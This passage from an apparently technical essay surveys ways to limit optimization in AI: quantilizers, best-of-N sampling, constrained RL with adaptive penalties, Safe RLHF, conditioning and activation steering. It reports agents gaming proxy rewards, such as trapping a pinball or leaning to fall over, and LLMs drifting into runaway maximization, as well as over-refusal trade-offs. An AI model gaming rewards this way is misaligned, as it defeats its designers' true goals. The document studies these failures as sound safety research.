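| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 or less | 100% |

A designer who lowers q will see estimated utility rise at every step, with no sign of the growing danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

MIRI reports that quantilization is the best strategy with this limit on harm. If a strategy gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, and that action caused all the harm, the strategy would break the limit. A designer who knows only the average harm of the trusted distribution therefore has to cap every action's probability at γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility under those caps by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1.

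### Where the bound breaks down

The bound covers a single decision. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, and each includes a bold option that people take 10% of the time, independently of the other two. Disaster follows only if the agent takes the bold option all three times, which people do 0.1% of the time. If the bold option ranks highest in each decision, a 0.1-quantilizer will always take it, so the chance of disaster rises to 100%, a thousand times the human rate.

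If the quantilizer ranks whole sequences of three decisions instead, the limit of ten times applies again and the chance is at most 1%. But the agent has much less freedom to improve each decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and shows how to compute the policy efficiently. It assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which isn't true of the three bold choices.

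The trusted distribution also has to be low in expected harm and contain good solutions. If its expected harm is 0.05, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm could be as high as 0.5. If it contains no good solution, the quantilizer won't find one. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes several decision rules, including quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. Such a distribution offers little protection because each dangerous option is as likely as each safe one.

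Even a distribution that does no harm overall can be a bad starting point. Suppose 10% of trusted actions do 9 units of harm that the utility function misses, and the other 90% do 1 unit of good that it also misses. These effects average out to zero. But if the harmful actions rank highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes one of them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formula for the largest possible expected loss from the missing effects:

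(k + (1 − q)c)/q

Here k is the average net harm of the trusted actions, and c is the most good any action can do. With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the loss is 9, as in the example. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the utility function can miss an arbitrarily large amount of good.

Quantilizers might also build other agents. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This is only partly reassuring, since people often write programs that maximize things. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that are also quantilizers.

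### Quantilizers in practice

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a small grid. One, two or four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and a faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Ordinary RL agents couldn't overcome the faulty reward, while quantilizing helped. An agent that picked at random among the tiles with high displayed rewards would average 0.45 with one good tile and 0.72 with four, so the benefit depends on good options outnumbering bad ones.

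Carey built quantilizers for three harder tasks by training them to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. The proxy rewards were deliberately poor. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, and an ordinary RL agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. In video pinball, the RL agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

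The quantilizers did better than the RL agents on the true goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, but it had just 380 demonstrations, so the best 1% came to about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

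Developers of language models already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the system picks the one that a reward model scores highest. The system can only pick a response that the model wrote, and the chance that the model writes a given response at least once in N tries is at most N times its chance in a single try. The expected harm is therefore at most N times that of a single response from the model, which is the quantilizer's bound with N in place of 1/q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that best-of-N is widely used even though recent theory finds it suboptimal and open to reward hacking. The bound becomes very loose when N is large, so it doesn't rule out reward hacking.

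*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of responses that look unusual, because a reward model is often accurate only for typical ones. This uses information that a quantilizer doesn't, but it works only if the system can recognize unusual responses.

A developer can't get a quantilizer just by asking a language model to choose at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model guards four servers by inspecting one at a time. If the model chose at random, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. When models made the choices, attackers succeeded 96.6% and 99.9% of the time because the choices were predictable. An ordinary random number generator outside the model would avoid this.

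The larger obstacle may be that limiting optimization takes too much computation or sacrifices too much performance. A 0.01-quantilizer that works by sampling has to generate and score at least 100 options to pick one from the top 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this as a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimization while a system is running would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, though it says refined versions might do better.

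### Language models with explicit targets

BioBlue (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether language models can hold a target over many steps, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted each task 10 times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with one or two numbers.

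| Task | What the rewards favored | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | A steady harvest that leaves enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one need near its target | Staying within 10 units of the target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two needs near their targets | Staying within 10 units of both targets | Both often drove one need far past its target |
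| Fill two stores with diminishing returns | Filling both about equally | Both often filled one and neglected the other |

The crop could reach at most 20 units, and a harvest of 5 per step would have kept it there. GPT-4o mini let the crop reach 20, then repeatedly took 2, 3 and 4 units, an average of 3, so the same task produced overshoot in both directions.

With two needs, the models often did well at first. In one run, GPT-4o mini seemed to manage both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second need after it had passed its target. By step 100, that need was 227 units too high. The model earned 9 for what it consumed on that step and lost 2,270 for the excess. In another run, it increased its consumption of one resource by 5 on almost every step and finished nearly 11,000 units above the target.

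In one run of the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by filling both stores, then put everything into the first from step 11 onward. On the final step, it earned about 0.9 for the harvest and lost 460 because the stores were so uneven. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but GPT-4o mini still neglected a store from step 6 onward in one run with this hint.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give an overall failure rate. They read the logs by hand to find patterns, and their published tables show selected failures. Some runs succeeded throughout. In a plain-language summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that models usually don't recover once they start to drift. In the two-need task, this is partly because a model can't reduce a need that is too high. It can only wait for the level to fall, by about 1 unit per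 step on average, so a need that is 200 units too high can't return to its target within 100 steps. But the models didn't wait, even though they had done so correctly when there was only one need.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four tentative explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or simply add separate goals together because their training did. Their internal state may also drift during a long, repetitive task.

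The logs fit the first explanation best. Cycling through 2, 3 and 4 doesn't maximize anything, and maximizing consumption wouldn't explain why the model raised it by exactly 5 at a time. Removing the history would be a good test, because the tasks can be done without it. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

The experiment also doesn't test whether training with set-point rewards works, because the models only read about these rewards in their prompts. It does show that a model told about a target can hold it for dozens of steps and then abandon it, even when the stated rewards strongly favor staying there.

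We can't tell from two small models from 2024 how often newer ones would do this. Finding out would take only about 5,000 short replies per model, enough to repeat all the tasks with and without the hint. Success would still be hard to interpret if the new model could write code, because it could hold both needs near their targets with a short program. That would be a sensible solution, but it would reveal little about tasks where no such program can make the decisions.

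## Holding behavior at a chosen level with constraints, feedback and conditioning

A designer can also leave the main reward unchanged and limit something measurable, such as collisions per race. In constrained RL, the agent maximizes its average reward J_R while keeping the average of the limited quantity, J_C, at or below a limit d. Limits are often easier to choose than penalties. A race steward can say whether 8 collisions per 100 overtaking chances is too many, but not whether the agent should lose 6.25 points for a collision.

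Training still uses a penalty, but feedback sets its size. The agent tries to increase the Lagrangian

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ is the penalty, also called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the penalty changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, and η sets the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price" for breaking the limit.

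### Why the penalty swings

The racing agent in the earlier example can't tell safe gaps from dangerous ones. When the penalty is below 6.25, it always passes and has 16 collisions per 100 gaps. When the penalty is above 6.25, it never passes. In this example, the limit is 8 collisions, η is 0.25 and the penalty starts at 5.

| Round | Penalty | What the agent does | Collisions per 100 gaps | Change in penalty |
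|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | always passes | 16 | +2 |
| 2 | 7 | never passes | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | always passes | 16 | +2 |
| 4 | 7 | never passes | 0 | −2 |

The average is exactly 8, but in every round the agent either always passes or never passes. Smaller steps don't fix this. With η at 0.05, the penalty climbs to 6.2 and then alternates between 6.6 and 6.2, and the agent still switches between the two extremes.

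The best policy within this limit is to pass in half of the gaps, chosen at random. Always passing breaks the limit and never passing earns nothing, so no deterministic policy does as well. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post explaining results from Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained decision problems, gives a similar example. In *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009) proved that, under mild conditions, some optimal policy for a problem with m limits mixes at most m + 1 deterministic policies, so one limit requires mixing at most two.

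No fixed penalty leads the agent to this mixture, since even at 6.25 it has no reason to prefer passing half the time. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can still meet its limits over time and earn close to the best possible reward if the penalty updates never stop. But the policy at any one moment may be far from the best, which is a problem for a developer who stops training and releases the current policy.

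Real agents also learn gradually, so their behavior lags behind the penalty. Suppose the racing agent starts at 14 collisions, with the penalty at 6.25. In each round, the penalty rises by half a point for every collision above the limit, or falls by half a point for every collision below it. The agent's collisions then fall by half a collision for every point the penalty is above 6.25, or rise at the same rate if it is below.

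| Round | Collisions, ordinary update | Collisions, with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 7.6 |

With the ordinary update, the penalty is still far too high when collisions fall to the limit, because it has accumulated the excess from every earlier round. The agent becomes much too cautious, the penalty then falls too far, and collisions are back up to about 14 by round 12. In the last column, the penalty also includes the current excess. This extra term shrinks as collisions approach the limit and turns negative below it, so the swings die out.

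### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the ordinary update as integral control, which engineers know to be prone to this kind of swing. They replaced it with the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule found in many industrial controllers:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · rise in cost)

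The last term responds to how much the cost has risen since the previous round, so the penalty can increase before the agent reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling.

They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary update, costs swung or overshot and settled slowly in most tasks. In a difficult task for a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most swings and kept the reward high, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Making the ordinary update much faster also controlled the cost, but the penalty swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

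Later results are less favorable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), reducing K_D from 1 to 0.001 on an object-pushing task raised the violation rate from 51% to nearly 100%. Both papers promote rival methods, which gave less incentive to find the best PID settings, but their results suggest that the settings matter a great deal.

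An alternative is to calculate the best penalty for the current policy in each round, but this gives another end-point optimum. The Lagrangian is linear in the penalty λ, so the best value is always zero or the largest allowed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bang-bang response and uses a nonlinear objective to avoid it.

### Limits for language models

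*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first work to combine constrained RL with RLHF. People judged answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The researchers wanted a cost of at most zero for every answer, but this was hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average cost instead.

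Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53% to 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts. The later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the adaptive penalty. A better test is the comparison between the adaptive penalty and seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Fixed penalties of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive one. A fixed penalty between 2 and 5 might have matched it, though finding that value would have taken more training runs.

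Later work shows that feedback can hold a language model near a chosen rate. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses PID control on a customer-service agent that can offer vouchers. One early rise in the penalty was enough to keep the agent within a 30% limit. When the limit was 20%, the agent later drifted back above it, and a second sharp rise in the penalty between steps 60 and 80 brought the rate down again. Dymetman's formula, by contrast, gives a single value of β for a target success rate and can't correct for drift.

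The same approach works without retraining the model. *CAPO* (2026) searches for better system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, and raises the penalty for breaking any limit that the current prompts break. Its searches reliably stayed within the limits across different kinds of task, unlike searches with fixed penalty weights.

A developer can also regulate the reward itself. An earlier method by Moskovitz and colleagues raises a reward model's score only until further increases stop improving the answers. The multiplier on that score can go as low as −1, so training can also lower a score that has gone too high. The original method passes the multiplier through a squashing function, which kept it high for too long after the score had reached its target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which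 adapts the method for comparison, cuts the multiplier off at its limits instead.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that standard Lagrangian training may work only on average over the run, so the model you have when training stops may not be a good one. It proposes taking a trial step for both the model and the penalty before each real step. It proves that this converges, but the main proof assumes the policy can produce any set of probabilities, which a real network can't do.

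### One policy, many levels

Constrained training aims at one level per run. In conditioning, the developer trains a single policy across many levels, and the user requests one when the policy runs. (The chess model Maia-2 does this with players' ratings.)

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) applies this to the return. A run that scored badly is still a correct example of how to get a low score, so the method labels every past run with the return it achieved. It then trains a network to predict the action from the situation and the label. At run time, the user requests a return. The agent subtracts each reward it receives from that target and aims for what is left.

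This can fail badly when luck affects the result. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

| Requested return | What past runs with that return did | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gambled | 1 |
| 5 | played safe | 5 |
| 10 | gambled | 1 |

Every run that earned 10 had gambled, so an agent asked for 10 always gambles and usually gets nothing. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier work that describes this as counting on luck. No run earned 7, so the result of asking for 7 depends on how the network interpolates between 5 and 10.

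Requests beyond the training data are also unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training places no constraint on what the policy does when asked for a return far above any in its training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried four requests, ranging from 80% of the best return in the data to twice an expert's return. No single request was best on every dataset, and on at least one, asking for 80% of the best return worked better than asking for all of it.

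Retraining for each target seems more accurate than conditioning. The method in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) changes an existing policy until its return matches a target, and it came very close to the targets on every task. It needed more updates when the target was further from the policy's original return. A developer who wants the convenience of conditioning can at least test a range of requests, record what each one achieves, and use that record to choose a request.

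A policy can also take the penalty weights as input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a simulated patrol agent this way, requiring it to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. While it ran, the weight on any neglected region kept rising until the agent went there. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs. Switching between extremes does no harm here, because a patrol is supposed to visit places in turn, but a car that alternated between ramming and yielding would be dangerous.

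Changing the weights can't produce some compromises, such as the delivery robot threading slowly through the lobby. But a user could request that behavior directly from a policy conditioned on a target result for each goal, such as 4 for progress and 4 for courtesy. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains policies of this kind. The training data would have to include runs in which the robot threaded slowly through the lobby.

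### Mixing two models

Another way to get intermediate behavior is to train two models and combine them. Suppose a base model gives a candid answer 50% of the time and a trained model does so 98% of the time. Sending half of the requests to each model gives candid answers 74% of the time, but every answer still comes from one of the two original models.

A developer can instead multiply the models' probabilities, raising the base model's to the power 1 − α and the trained model's to the power α, then rescale them to add up to 1. If the trained model is the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β, the result is proportional to

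π₀(y)^(1−α) · (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))^α = π₀(y) · exp(αr(y)/β)

This is the best policy for a penalty of β/α, so the developer can cover a range of penalties with one training run. But the behavior doesn't change in proportion to α. In the example, α = 0.25 gives 73% candid answers, 0.5 gives 88% and 0.75 gives 95%. Values of α above 1 go beyond the trained model and amplify any errors in its reward.

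The formula applies to whole responses. Language models write one token at a time, and mixing their probabilities at each step only approximates the formula. No such formula covers averaging the networks' parameters, so a developer has to measure what each setting does.

### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without retraining. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) explains that it relies on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a behavior. The developer adds a multiple of that direction:

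h ← h + αd

Here h is the internal state at one layer, d is the direction and α is the strength, which can be negative.

Even if steering changes the internal state smoothly, it can change behavior very unevenly. Suppose a model refuses with probability σ(v), where σ is the usual S-shaped function and v depends on the request, and each unit of steering adds 1 to v.

| Request | v | Refused with no steering | α = 2 | α = 4 |
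|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −6 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| Harmless but looks harmful | −1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Harmful | 3 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The change mostly affects harmless requests that look harmful. Steering every request by the same amount moves the threshold for refusing without widening the gap between harmless and harmful requests. If the model always gives its most likely response, refusal of the look-alike request jumps from never to always at α = 1.

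In real models, the usable range of steering strengths has to be found separately for each layer and behavior. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), settings that worked at layer 22 of a model with 2 billion parameters made its text incoherent at layer 24, where the internal activity was about 2.5 times as strong and the method scaled its push to match. At a late layer of a larger model, most features needed a stronger push than the researchers had tried. The usable range may therefore lie between strengths that have no effect and strengths that make the text incoherent.

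Some behaviors hardly respond to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the effect varied dramatically between concepts and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. Steering in a straight line may also be the wrong approach. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that steering along a curve works best where the model's internal activity for a behavior is strongly curved.

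Steering one behavior can change others, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tries to predict which ones, and in which direction, before anyone applies the steering. A model can also regain one trait without returning to normal in other ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares an ordinary version of Qwen3.6-27B with malicious and steered versions. In the compassion test, the ordinary version's answers averaged several hundred tokens and the steered versions' answers were far shorter, a difference that a compassion score alone would not show.

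### When the wrong cases meet the limit

With all of these methods, an agent can meet the target on average but act in the wrong cases. Better information can even make this worse. Suppose the racing agent learns to tell the safe gaps (a 2% risk of collision) from the dangerous ones (30%), and the limit is still 8 collisions per 100 gaps. Passing in all 50 safe gaps causes 1 collision on average, so the limit allows 7 more. To maximize its passes, the agent also passes in 23 of the dangerous gaps.

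The agent collides as often as the limit allows. If a collision does as much harm as ten passes do good, those 73 passes and 8 collisions are worth about −7 in total, whereas passing only in the safe gaps would be worth 40.

The designer can fix this with separate limits, such as 2 collisions per 100 safe gaps and none in dangerous ones. An overall limit of 1 would have the same effect on this track. But on a track with fewer safe gaps, collisions in those gaps would not use up the overall limit, so the agent could also collide in dangerous ones.

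*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same problem in Safe RLHF and calls it safety compensation. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, their average of −2.5 is within the limit of zero, even though the second answer is harmful. The paper's method, RePO, counts only costs above zero, so a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one.

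| Model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF kept the Llama model's average cost comfortably within the limit, but nearly a quarter of the model's answers still exceeded it. RePO did better on both models, and average helpfulness rose slightly, so the models hadn't simply refused everything. But RePO's penalty never falls during training, and the published results don't include a separate test of over-refusal, so a model could still be refusing many harmless requests that look harmful.

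To control both errors, a designer needs a limit on each. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, a rule that at most 1% of all answers may be harmful would allow the model to carry out all 10. Separate limits on the over-compliance and over-refusal rates prevent this, but the model may not be able to meet both. When the danger scores of harmful and harmless requests were two standard deviations apart, no threshold could bring both error rates below 15.9%. If the designer set both limits at 5%, both penalties would keep rising, a sign that the model needs to get better at telling the requests apart.

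*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets a separate limit for each spending budget an agent works under. Each budget also has its own penalty, which rises when the agent overspends that budget too often, so good results with a generous budget can't hide overspending with a tight one. The method omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorted the penalties in the abstention experiments and would do the same here.

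Dividing cases too finely brings the swings back. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a network to set a different penalty for every situation makes the swings worse, partly because the network generalizes and can penalize safe situations that resemble dangerous ones.

Some violations are too serious to be limited only on average, as a penalty does. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian agent controlling a simulated quadrotor drone had a serious violation rate of 35% at its best and 59% at the end of training. The paper's own method had none, because a separate check overrides the agent's action whenever it predicts a violation. This works only if the check can recognize the dangerous cases, and if it overrides safe actions too often, the agent will be overcautious again.
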